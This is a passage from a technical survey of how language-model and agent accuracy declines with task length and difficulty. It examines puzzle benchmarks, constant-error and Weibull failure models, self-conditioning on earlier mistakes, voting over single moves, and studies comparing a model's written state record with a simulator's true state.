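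Their Rubik's Cube results don't fit that order. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, more than any other puzzle in the set except Sudoku's unfiltered grids, yet every model solved the first three levels. This is probably because the prompt lists the turns that scrambled the cube. A model can solve it by reversing each turn, starting with the last, without knowing where any coloured square is, so the huge number of positions need not make the puzzle hard.

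### One threshold for seven very different models

*Beyond Accuracy* tested seven models on sums of K products of single digits, such as 3 × 2 + 6 × 5 when K is 2. All seven got every problem right up to K = 12 and none right from K = 30 to K = 200. Models with 8 billion and 235 billion parameters failed at the same point. The paper concludes that no transformer, the type of network behind these models, can hold more than 20 to 30 intermediate results at once, whatever its size.

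The problem doesn't require holding that many results. A person with a pencil would work out each product and add it to a running total, keeping only the total and their place in the list. The prompt told the models to solve the problem step by step, so they could have done the same.

Other results in the paper are hard to reconcile with a shared memory limit. Qwen3 235B was still right more than 40% of the time when adding 101 single digits, so it's hard to see why it could never add up 30 small products. All seven models also scored zero on chains of 12 dependent arithmetic steps, whereas Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, got 24 steps right in 87% of attempts in Zhao's experiment. Zhao's problems were different and Qwen3-8B is a reasoning model, but the gap is still large.

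A limit on answer length could produce the same threshold in every model, but the paper doesn't report whether there was one. A sum of 30 products takes 59 operations, so if models wrote about 17 tokens per operation and the limit were 1,000 tokens, they would all reach the limit at about 30 branches. Parameter count would make no difference, because a large model needs about as many tokens as a small one to write out the working.

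The number of problems at each level is also unclear. The paper gives it as 50, but reports scores such as 17% and 67%, which are possible with six problems (one or four correct) but not with 50. Elsewhere the paper mentions 50 problems for each type of difficulty, which would leave three or four for each of the 14 branch counts. A model that gets four out of four right could have a true success rate as low as 47%. The study also skipped from 12 branches to 20, so its results don't show exactly where the drop occurs.

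Chance can't explain the whole pattern, since all seven models scored zero at every count from 30 upwards. But the uniform threshold probably results more from the test than from a property of transformers, because the same models' results differed clearly on several other types of difficulty. When asked to add a number to itself many times, Llama 3 8B failed from 25 repetitions, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was still perfect at 300, apparently because Haiku multiplied instead of adding.

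Anyone with the original answers could check whether the failed ones stop partway through the sum. If they do, the researchers could raise the limit on answer length and rerun the test. Otherwise, they could ask the models to keep a running total, which would show whether the problem was holding many results at once.

### Problems with a sharp change of their own

A sharp drop can also come from the problem itself. The standard example is 3-SAT, a logic puzzle made up of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A clause holds if at least one of its three parts does, and the task is to decide whether any assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause hold.

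The important number is the ratio of clauses to variables, α = m/n. For a random formula, each clause rules out one in eight of the 2^n possible choices, so the average number of solutions is

2^n × (7/8)^m = (2 × (7/8)^α)^n.

A random 3-SAT formula with 75 variables has an average of about 3 billion solutions at three clauses per variable and 0.0003 at six. The average drops below one at a ratio of about 5.19, but most formulas stop having solutions at a lower ratio, because a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions pull the average up. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) puts this threshold at about 4.267, where a random formula is as likely to have a solution as not. The change gets sharper as the number of variables grows, so almost every large formula below the threshold has a solution and almost none above it does.

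A program that answers "yes, there is a solution" to every formula scores close to 100% on large formulas below the transition and close to 0% on those above it. Its accuracy drops steeply even though it does the same thing throughout. A tester who saw this drop while raising the number of clauses might wrongly conclude that the program had run out of capacity.

Difficulty also rises and falls along this scale. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024), an earlier version of the same study, divides the problems into three regions. Formulas with few clauses are easy because they have many solutions, and those with many clauses are easy because contradictions appear quickly. The hard formulas lie between them, near the transition. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) shows the same pattern for a conventional solver working on formulas with 75 variables, where the number of guesses the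 solver needed peaked at a ratio of about 4.26.

That peak in difficulty makes 3-SAT a useful test of how a model works. A model that guesses from the number of clauses will do well at both ends and badly in the middle, but so will a model that searches properly and stops too early. The 2025 study found that accuracy fell significantly on the harder formulas and interpreted this as a sign that models rely on statistical shortcuts. It found signs of real reasoning in only one model, DeepSeek R1.

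*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* separates the two explanations more directly, by using formulas with few clauses but no solution. Such formulas are rare. A model that judges by the ratio will wrongly classify them as solvable, while a model that searches may find the contradiction. The researchers can then raise the number of variables while keeping the ratio low, so the transition in the problem can't cause a drop in the curve.

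### Failures on easy questions

An accuracy curve shows how a model responds to rising difficulty only if problems get harder for the model as the number on the horizontal axis goes up. Comparing curves across puzzles also requires a single scale of difficulty that covers them all. The nine-puzzle results cast doubt on such a scale, since four of the six models failed the easiest Sudoku but all six passed the third level of Rubik's Cube.

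*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test published in November, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

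The best five models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a group of variants counted only if the model answered every variant correctly on every run, their average fell to 85.8%. All five could solve at least one question in every group within four tries, so they failed to use an ability they had. Across all 18 models, the gap between best and consistent performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

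These figures overstate, by design, how often models fail on easy questions in general, because each group started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in trials. Visual questions produced 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to think helped much less with these than with text. A person would find counting mugs far easier than programming-contest problems, which leading models can solve. Whether the answer depends on looking closely at a picture matters more for a model than how hard a person would find the question.

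Failures unrelated to the difficulty parameter count toward an accuracy curve's lapse rate. A tester shouldn't take a few such failures on small puzzles as the start of a decline.

### Predicting the shape

A problem's theoretical difficulty for computers is a poor guide to whether models fail suddenly or gradually. The sharpest drops that Srivastava and colleagues describe are on the Tower of Hanoi and on finding the order for multiplying a series of matrices that needs the fewest calculations, where models fail at around 7 to 10 matrices. Efficient methods exist for both problems. No known method solves every large graph-colouring problem quickly, yet an open OpenAI model's accuracy fell only from 100% to 77% as graphs grew from 12 to 40 points.

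What grows with difficulty is a better guide to whether accuracy will drop sharply or decline steadily. If a bigger problem only adds steps of the same kind, the constant-error model is a good first guess, and accuracy should decline steadily with the number of steps. Adding up lists of numbers and walking through mazes come closest to this. Even then, the decline will look steep if each level of difficulty adds many steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi.

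Accuracy is more likely to drop sharply if bigger problems require more guessing. Each extra guess with three options triples the number of combinations to search. If the next level of difficulty adds five such guesses, a model that could only just search every combination at the previous level can search less than 1% of them. Hard Sudokus are somewhat like this, because a wrong digit may not cause a visible contradiction until many cells later. Accuracy should decline more gradually on Sudokus that never require a guess.

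Accuracy can rise when a bigger problem gives the model more information about the answer. In cryptarithmetic, each letter of a sum such as SEND + MORE = MONEY stands for a different digit. The open OpenAI model's accuracy on these puzzles rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer. A puzzle can have at most ten different letters because there are only ten digits, but each extra column adds another equation that the digits have to satisfy, which may make wrong answers easier to rule out.

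The way a model works also affects the shape of the curve. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) uses more than 23 million logic statements to compare two kinds of proof problem sets. Broad, shallow sets contain many varied problems that take a few steps each, while narrow, deep sets have little variety but require long chains of steps. Written reasoning helped on the broad sets and hurt on the deep ones, where models that answered directly did up to 50 percentage points better. The researchers suggest that a long written chain dilutes the information the model needs. So two models could produce different curves on the same problems just because one of them writes out its reasoning.

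None of these features reliably predicts whether accuracy will drop sharply or steadily. Chains of arithmetic involve no guessing, yet GPT-4o Mini went from 100% at four steps to zero at five in *Beyond Accuracy*. The problem sets also change several things at once. A 9-by-9 Sudoku has more cells, digits and constraints than a 4-by-4 one, and requires more guesses. A cleaner experiment would use 9-by-9 grids with the same number of empty cells and vary only how many guesses a solver needs. If accuracy dropped sharply as the guesses increased, search would be the cause. If accuracy stayed level as the guesses increased, but fell when the experimenter emptied more cells without adding guesses, the number of steps would be the cause.

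## How the error rate per step changes as tasks get longer

The constant-error model is a reasonable first guess at how fast success will fall when longer problems only add more steps of the same kind. It assumes that an AI is as reliable at step 100 as at step 1. Researchers can check this by scoring each step separately, and they often find that the error rate changes from earlier to later steps.

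### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn of a conversation, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. If the total is 12 and the dictionary pairs "table" with −30, the correct reply is −18.

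The team tested four sizes of Qwen3 and three of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and told them to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

A constant error rate of 4.5% per turn would also bring success down to 50% after 15 turns. To find out whether the rate was constant, Sinha and colleagues scored every turn separately. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake didn't count again. Accuracy per turn still fell as the conversation went on.

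Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although most of the smaller ones were also almost perfect at the start. A single-turn test would have shown little of the difference between them.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Later turns might be harder because the conversation is longer or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. These increase together in an ordinary run, so Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with prepared ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is correct, any decline since the first turn must come from the length of the conversation. If accuracy falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, the mistakes themselves must be lowering it.

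With a fully correct history, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, but the drop was smaller in larger models, and three models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Wrong answers in the history lowered accuracy further, even in the largest models, an effect the team call self-conditioning.

The team's scoring rule may exaggerate this effect. Suppose the last total in the history is wrong by 10 and the model corrects it by reporting the true total. The change from the previous total is then wrong by 10, so the turn counts as an error. If the team scored the prepared histories by this rule, some of the apparent errors could be corrections. Also comparing each answer with the true total would show whether they are.

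Self-conditioning also can't explain the first mistake in a run, because there is no earlier mistake to copy. A Tower of Hanoi checker rejects an answer at its first wrong move, so later wrong moves don't affect the score. Self-conditioning can lower that score only through mistakes in the model's working that the model might otherwise have corrected before answering. It matters more on tasks that allow recovery, where one mistake can lead to many others.

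Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when the software kept only the most recent turns in its context. Dropping old turns is safe in a running sum, where the next total depends only on the last total and the new word, but in many other tasks it would remove information the model needs. The result also doesn't show whether the length of the history or the mistakes in it caused the errors, because dropping old turns reduces both.

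*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had models process simple items while keeping a counter, which they wrote down and read back at every step. Inserting blocks of text into the conversation hurt their counting far more than their processing of the current item. That fits the running-sum results, in which models were much better at looking up a number or adding two numbers than at keeping the total.

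### What thinking changes

Sinha and colleagues repeated the experiment with thinking turned on in the Qwen3 models. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever share of the answers in the history was wrong, even when all of them were. Telling ordinary models to reason step by step did not have this effect. The researchers suggest that training with rewards for correct answers makes a model less likely to continue patterns in its input. The software also deletes the thinking from earlier turns, and the new thinking did not refer back to earlier answers.

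Asking models to check their previous totals was less successful. The Gemma models improved at first, but the checking filled their context windows sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models often made new mistakes while checking.

Thinking doesn't protect models from every kind of earlier mistake. *Contextual Drag* (2026) showed reasoning models errors before they attempted competition problems. On problems from the 2024 AIME, accuracy fell from 66% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 65% to 49% for Qwen3-32B. The effect varied a good deal, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better with the errors on one other set of problems. A wrong idea about how to solve a problem may be harder to ignore than a wrong total, which a model can replace by adding the numbers again.

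Solving a problem reliably at first may not help a model solve it after mistakes in the conversation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) had models attempt spatial puzzles 50 times each, with and without earlier mistakes in the conversation. After two mistaken turns, GPT-4.1 was hardly more likely to solve the puzzles it had originally solved most reliably than to solve the others (the rank correlation was 0.13). For Gemini 2.5 Pro the correlation was 0.73, so the puzzles that were easier for it mostly remained so. The mistakes could still have lowered its accuracy on every puzzle without changing how the puzzles ranked.

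Nor does thinking make the error rate constant. Raju and Netrapalli tested only reasoning models, and the constant-error formula fitted their data poorly.

### How many steps models managed in 2025

Sinha and colleagues also gave models a list of words in one message and asked for the final total. They searched for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column of the table gives the constant error rate that would produce the same result.

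| Model | Longest list | Equivalent error per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 0.05% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add up more than six numbers. Addition may not remain a useful test, because a network could in principle learn to add a list in parallel instead of step by step. Models were therefore also tested on multiplying a chain of small matrices, a task that probably can't be shortened in this way. Without written reasoning, they couldn't multiply even two matrices, and written reasoning again helped a great deal.

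These counts are now out of date. On METR's software and research tasks, the 50% horizon was about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. Those tasks have little in common with keeping a running sum, so the gain can't be converted into a number of additions.

### A million moves without a mistake

If a long history makes a model less reliable, software can remove that history. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* for a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small, non-reasoning OpenAI model, and made separate calls to it for every move. Each call contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model replied with one move and the resulting position, which the software passed to the next call.

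The error rate of these calls hardly changed as the number of disks grew. When the model gave an answer of normal length, it was wrong roughly once in a thousand times. That is far too often for a million moves, so the team added voting. The software asked the same question repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. The right answer then wins with probability

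1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.999, small increases in k make an enormous difference:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong decision | Chance of a million-move solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | about 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes, and the system completed the puzzle without a wrong move. Each extra vote cuts the error rate by a factor of about a thousand, so the required lead, k, has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

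Voting on single moves is essential. If each call produced 10,000 moves, only about one answer in 22,000 would be entirely correct, and the software would need a vast number of calls to get a correct answer several times.

The formula also assumes that wrong votes are independent. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, two separate runs never went wrong on the same move. At an error rate of one in a thousand, independence predicts that the first two votes would both be wrong on about one move in the whole puzzle, but in the full run this happened much more often. One move took 18 rounds of voting. The team reduced the problem by discarding any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because about 10% of the model's unusually long answers were wrong.

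So the errors were independent enough for voting to work, though not quite independent even here. The run is good evidence that individual Hanoi moves don't get much harder as disks are added, at least when a model is given a strategy and a correct position. It doesn't show that gpt-4.1-mini can keep track of 20 disks for a million moves, because the software stored the position and voting removed the mistakes from it.

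Voting helped much less in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, where taking a majority vote at each turn improved Gemma 3 12B's performance only slightly. This may be because all the votes in a turn came from the same conversation, so anything in it that misled the model affected all of them.

### Steps that voting can't fix

GPT-5.2 with voting solved almost every Checker Jumping puzzle with 14 or 16 checkers per side and none with 15 or 17. Pushkin and Abbé explain this pattern by measuring each move separately. They gave the model the correct position at every point in the solution and sampled at least 50 answers per position.

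On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% on any move. But in Checker Jumping, the models were almost always right on most moves and wrong more than half the time on a few. These hard moves appeared for o4-mini at 12 checkers per side and for GPT-5.2 at 15.

Voting raises the error rate on steps where one wrong answer is more common than the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. If voting continues until one answer leads by three votes, the right answer wins only 23% of the time. If the required lead is ten, it wins less than 2% of the time. The models did tend to repeat their mistakes. On one difficult move, 100 attempts by GPT-5.2 produced only two answers, one 78 times and the other 22 times. With 17 checkers per side, the model often gave the same wrong answer in all 17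 preliminary votes.

The average error rate is of little use to a tester in this situation. Suppose a solution takes 255 moves, and a model is perfect on 252 of them but wrong 60% of the time on the other three. Its average error rate is 0.7% per move. If every move had that error rate, the model would solve the problem 16% of the time without voting and over 99.9% of the time with it. Instead, it succeeds 6% of the time without voting and 1% with it.

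Different models had trouble with largely different moves, so the difficulty doesn't come from the rules of the puzzle, and a vote among several models might get past many of the hard moves. A model's accuracy on a hard move also depends on where it starts. On its hardest move with 15 checkers per side, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when asked for that move directly, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier and continued through the hard move, and every time when it started two or three moves earlier.

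LEAD uses this by combining predictions that started from different positions. When Pushkin and Abbé removed that part of the method, o4-mini's success rate with 13 checkers per side fell from 76% to zero. The method uses many tokens. GPT-5.2 took about 43 million for a solution with 17 checkers per side, or about 135,000 per move.

A little history therefore helps in Checker Jumping, although it did harm in the running sum. The difference may be whether the history is correct. When GPT-5.2 was asked to predict eight moves at a time and got the first one right, it almost always got the other seven right too. Here a correct move makes later moves more likely to be correct, just as Sinha and colleagues found that mistakes make further mistakes more likely. Neither result fits the assumption that steps are independent.

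### Agents on realistic tasks

Steps in practical work are harder to score than moves in a puzzle. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), human experts labelled 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or incorrect. The steps came from 1,000 attempts by AI agents at answering questions, doing research and using software tools.

Even in successful attempts, 4% to 14% of steps were incorrect across the four sets of tasks. Agents must therefore have recovered from some mistakes or made mistakes that didn't matter, and the constant-error model allows for neither.

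The share of correct steps can also be misleading. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, solved the fewest tasks but had a fairly high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up on difficult tasks before it had time to make many mistakes. Under the labelling rule, every later step that depends on a mistake also counts as incorrect until the agent corrects it, so one early mistake can produce ten incorrect steps. Fan and colleagues recommend also checking where the first error occurs.

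The same problem affects the best-known result in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*. On long tasks, the agents' average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of an attempt to 44% in the last third. The paper interprets this as a rising error rate, but it also reports that agents rarely recovered from a mistake. If steps that carry an earlier mistake forward count as wrong, accuracy will fall even when the chance of a new mistake stays constant. For example, in a 30-step task with a 2% chance of a new mistake at each step and no recovery, average accuracy falls from 90% in the first ten steps to 60% in the last ten.

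The first mistake typically came about a third of the way through an attempt. This is the average position expected if the error rate per step is constant and about 86% of attempts fail. If the rate rose steadily, the first mistake would come later, unless nearly every attempt failed.

Another experiment in the paper gives better evidence that the error rate per step rises. An agent had to follow a hidden chain of nodes, inspecting each one to find the next. Seven of the nine models solved every two-step chain. If the error rate per step were constant, the success rate at 16 steps would be the square of the rate at eight. The table shows the three models that still did well at eight steps (the others scored 20% or less).

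| Model | 8 steps | 16 steps, if error is constant | 16 steps, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 75% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 44% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 44% | 0% |

All the scores are close to multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 attempts per cell. With so few attempts, DeepSeek-V3's shortfall could be chance, but the other two models' shortfalls are too large for that. All three models date from 2024, so we can learn little about current agents from the step counts themselves.

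In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran a larger study of ten open models, with 23,392 attempts at 396 tasks. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours, and gave partial credit for completed subtasks. On software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. On document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

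The time a person needs for a task is not what makes agents fail at it. Khanal and colleagues point out that this time can differ greatly from the number of actions an agent has to take. The longest tasks also differ in kind from the shortest. A short software task might be to fix one function, while a very long one might be to convert a program from Python 2 to Python 3. The decline in software scores reflects both more steps and harder steps, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

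Khanal and colleagues also tried to detect "meltdowns", in which an agent stops working coherently and starts looping or contradicting itself. They calculated the entropy of an agent's last five actions, which measures how evenly the agent spread them over different tools. They counted a sudden rise to a high value as a meltdown. By this measure, meltdowns were most common in the strongest models, at up to 19% of attempts.

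Entropy is a poor match for the definition of a meltdown. An agent that only repeats one action has an entropy of zero, so the method would miss the simplest kind of loop. An agent that tries five different tools in a row has the highest possible entropy, whether it is confused or just thorough. Khanal and colleagues tuned the thresholds on attempts that people had labelled as meltdowns, which should help. The high meltdown rate among strong models may still partly reflect their use of more varied tools, though the team attributes it to more ambitious strategies.

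Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in agents by reading notes on failed attempts from three existing tests. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resemble it. In most of these, the agent kept repeating a mistake. Repetition alone doesn't show that the first mistake caused the later ones, because an agent that misunderstands a task will also keep making the same mistake.

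### The half-life hypothesis

Ord first proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. The agent's chance of success would then have a half-life, halving each time the task length increases by a fixed amount. This would make sense if long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed. It also implies that an agent an hour into a task is as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just started.

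Ord offered a constant error rate as a baseline, and METR's results for people already departed from it. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant rate predicts 6% success at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded on over 20%. People might be better than models at correcting their mistakes, but Ord noted that averaging people of different ability could produce the same curve.

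Ord withdrew the hypothesis after Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve. In this curve, the failure rate falls over the course of a task if the parameter k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k for leading models ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, with no clear link to model size. The choice of curve matters most when high reliability is needed. An agent that completes one-hour tasks 50% of the time would complete 52-second tasks 99% of the time if its failure rate is constant. If k is 0.6, it would reach 99% only on tasks of 3 seconds or less.

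The data don't show which curve is right. The Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's logistic curve for seven others. The two curves are close near the 50% horizon, but Ord reports that their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20. Hamilton calculates that telling them apart on very easy tasks would take at least 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

A more basic difficulty is that these analyses use only the length of each task and whether the agent succeeded, with no record of when it went wrong. Task length is also measured in human time, not the agent's own working time. METR (2026) warns that a time horizon is not how long an AI can work independently, and that AI systems are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve. Hamilton adds that long tasks in the data also tend to be difficult.

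### How pooled tasks hide the error rate

Mixing easy and hard tasks can make a rising failure rate look like a falling one. Suppose a test has equal numbers of four kinds of task, and an agent's 50% horizons on them are 5, 20, 80 and 320 minutes. Within each kind, the agent's failure rate rises in proportion to the time it has already spent on the task (k = 2). The agent then succeeds on only 6% of tasks that are twice as long as its 50% horizon for that kind.

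| Task length | Average success | Constant rate, matched at 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 72% | 72% |
| 20 minutes | 61% | 52% |
| 40 minutes | 47% | 27% |
| 80 minutes | 36% | 7% |
| 160 minutes | 23% | 0.6% |

The average declines far more slowly than a constant error rate predicts. A Weibull curve fitted to these figures has a k of about 0.55, close to the lower end of Hamilton's estimates for leading models, although the agent becomes less reliable with time on every task. At 160 minutes, nearly all the remaining successes come from the easiest kind of task.

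Zhao points out that demographers have long known this effect. Frail people tend to die first, so a group's death rate can fall with age even while each member's risk is rising.

Pooling can mislead in the other direction if longer tasks have harder steps. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong in 20-step tasks and 3% wrong in 40-step tasks, and both rates stay constant within each task. Its success rate falls from 82% to 30%, whereas a 1% error rate at both lengths would give 67% at 40 steps. An analyst who assumed the steps were equally hard would wrongly conclude that the agent gets worse as it works. Even an error rate that fell slightly during each task could appear to rise.

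A single average error rate is a poor basis for forecasts. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* reports a mean reliability of 0.61 per step and uses it to project success of 42% on 8-step tasks and 24% on 100-step tasks. But if each step succeeded 61% of the time, only 2% of 8-step tasks would succeed. The projections could make sense only as averages over many combinations of model and task, a few of which hardly ever fail. Almost none of those combinations would then have a success rate near 24% on 100-step tasks.

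Repeated attempts at the same tasks show how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier test of customer-service tasks in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts but completed 25% of the tasks on all eight attempts. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have completed only about 2% of them all eight times. GPT-4o must have been highly reliable on some tasks and much worse on others.

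### A baseline, not a law

Chen and colleagues deliberately avoid calling observed trends in long tasks "laws", and the constant-error model should be treated with the same caution. The model worked well enough for Meyerson and colleagues to plan a million-move run from a small sample of single moves. But they had first made every call short, similar to the others and free of earlier mistakes, and few real tasks meet those conditions.

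A model with a constant error rate per step is still worth fitting first, because departures from it suggest what to investigate. If success falls faster than the model predicts, the cause might be a long history, harder steps or a limit on what the agent can track. If it falls more slowly, the agent may be correcting its mistakes, or the test may mix easy tasks with hard ones.

Another question in the survey is how much of an agent's ability on long tasks comes from the language model and how much from the software around it. In the Hanoi experiments, models that wrote the whole solution at once made a mistake within a few hundred moves, while a small model called once per move, with voting, completed over a million. An error rate per step is meaningful only with a description of what the model sees at each step and what corrects its mistakes.

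## Comparing the model's record of a problem with its true state

A per-step error rate shows how often steps go wrong but not why. A model may track every disk correctly and still make a bad move, or it may make a move that would be sensible if its record of the position were right. To tell these apart, several teams have had models write down the state of a problem as they work and checked these records against a simulator. The teams disagree about what goes wrong first.

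### Three simulated environments

In a June 2026 study, Song and Cai built three environments in which a simulator tracks the true state after every action. In StatefulPuzzle, an agent moves objects between rooms, containers and slots to complete a series of goals in order. In GraphNav, it has to reach a target room through doors that may depend on keys and switches, and some paths are decoys. In ToolDAG, it has to produce a required result by calling software tools that need the outputs of earlier tools.

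Difficulty depends on state size and state dependency. In StatefulPuzzle, state size is the number of rooms, containers and items. State dependency is the number of conditions on each action. For example, opening a door might require one key at low dependency, but a key and several switches in the right positions at high dependency.

At each step, one call to the model (the Planner) picks an action based on the agent's written record, and another (the Updater) then revises the record. A third call checks the action for errors but can't change it. The team ran 100 attempts for every combination of size and dependency, with up to 40 steps per attempt.

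The agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, always succeeded in StatefulPuzzle at size 5 and never at size 20 or 40. At size 10, it did worse as dependency rose. In GraphNav, size and dependency both affected success considerably. In ToolDAG, higher dependency lowered success even at size 5. Song and Cai call the change a phase transition, by analogy with boiling water, but claim only that success changes sharply on the grid they tested.

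They then tested sizes closer together, at the lowest dependency, to estimate each model's breaking point.

| Model | Estimated breaking point (state size) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 9.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.9 |

This table doesn't support Song and Cai's conclusion that stronger models break later, because GPT-4o mini, a smaller, cheaper version of GPT-4o, broke last. The estimates have no margins of error, so the order of the middle models may not mean much. All four models are from 2024 and 2025, so the sizes are also weak evidence of what current models can track.

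A constant error rate per step can't explain the failure in StatefulPuzzle. With 100 attempts per setting, Haiku's true success rate was probably at least 96% at size 5 and at most 4% at size 20. For one error rate to produce both figures, the size-20 solution would have to be about 80 times as long as the size-5 solution, but no attempt could last more than 40 steps.

The step limit could cause a sudden failure. Larger puzzles may need more actions, and even a perfect agent would fail a puzzle that takes 45 actions, because that exceeds the limit. Song and Cai don't report how long the shortest solutions are. But GPT-4o mini, with the same setup, didn't break until about size 19, so puzzles of size 14 to 18 must be solvable within the limit. The limit therefore can't explain why Haiku broke at size 14, though it might explain some of the failures at size 40.

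An effect of solution length is harder to rule out, because an agent with more objects to move has to track more things for longer. In a separate comparison, changing the maximum length of the task made a significant difference, but changing the number of available actions had no clear effect. So the main results show that the agent fails on larger puzzles, but not how much of this comes from size alone.

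### Whether the record fails before the actions

Song and Cai's main evidence that the agent loses track of the world comes from the order of events. They define two failure times. The record fails at

τ_W = the first step at which average agreement with the true state over the last h steps is below 50%.

The actions fail at

τ_A = the first step at which the agent tries something the true state doesn't allow.

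The comparison covered failed attempts near the breaking point, for two models in each environment. The model's record of the problem failed before its actions did in 71% to 78% of these attempts, and both failed at the same step in 22% to 26%. The actions failed first in at most 3%. The median gap between the two failures was two steps in every case.

The record also became steadily less accurate before the first invalid action. Three steps before that action, 79% to 88% of the record agreed with the true state, compared with 37% to 46% at the step of the action itself.

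The average accuracy can fall steadily even if individual records don't. The median gap of two steps suggests that about half the records were already less than 50% accurate two steps before the invalid action. The average at that point was still between 63% and 73%, so the other records must have been mostly correct. If Song and Cai averaged over only a step or so (they don't give the value of h), some records probably went wrong abruptly, at different times in different attempts.

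The ordering is good evidence that the Updater in this agent often fails before the Planner makes an illegal move. It's weaker evidence about the model's own grasp of the situation, because the record is text that one model call writes and another reads. The network's activations might represent the problem's state more or less accurately than that text does.

The two failure times are also based on different kinds of error. The Updater can fail by getting many facts wrong, but the Planner fails only by breaking a rule. A Planner that keeps carrying an object back and forth between two rooms has not failed, because every move is valid. Models got stuck in loops like this when Su and colleagues showed them the Tower of Hanoi position after every move. In Song and Cai's analysis, such an agent might make many useless moves before losing track of the state, and the record would still count as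 the first thing to fail.

The analysis also leaves out every attempt in which only one of the two failures occurred. Suppose 100 attempts fail. In 50, the record goes wrong and an invalid action follows. In the other 50, the agent takes an invalid action while its record is correct, and the attempt ends before the record can go wrong. The analysis would count only the first 50, so the record would appear to fail first every time, even though the Planner caused half of the failures. Song and Cai counted between 61 and 88 attempts for each model and environment. They don't report how many they left out, or whether an invalid action ends an attempt.

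Song and Cai set a conservative threshold for failure. They count the record as failed only when more than half of it is wrong, even though a single wrong fact can cause an invalid move. Under a stricter rule, the record would fail earlier, which could only increase the share of attempts in which it fails first.

### A gradual loss of state in a sorting puzzle

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a 2026 paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Guo, Wu and Yiu also conclude that models lose track of the state, but they found a gradual decline. In their main task, a model must put a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours. They measure difficulty by "depth", the fewest swaps needed, which ranges from 1 to 60.

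The minimum number of swaps needed equals the number of pairs in the wrong order relative to the target, and swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order reduces that number by one. A model that accurately tracks the row's current order can therefore solve the puzzle without planning.

Guo and colleagues found that accuracy fell below 50% at depths between 19 and 31, depending on the model. Among the twelve models they tested, the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B had the lowest crossing point and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini the highest. They call this point the deterministic horizon. It is a 50% horizon, and there is no sudden drop there. For GPT-4o, they fitted an error rate that starts at about 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step:

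success ≈ exp(−0.02d − 0.001d(d + 1)/2),

where d is the depth. The table compares this with a constant error rate that gives the same horizon.

| Depth | GPT-4o, measured | Rising error | Constant error |
|---|---|---|---|
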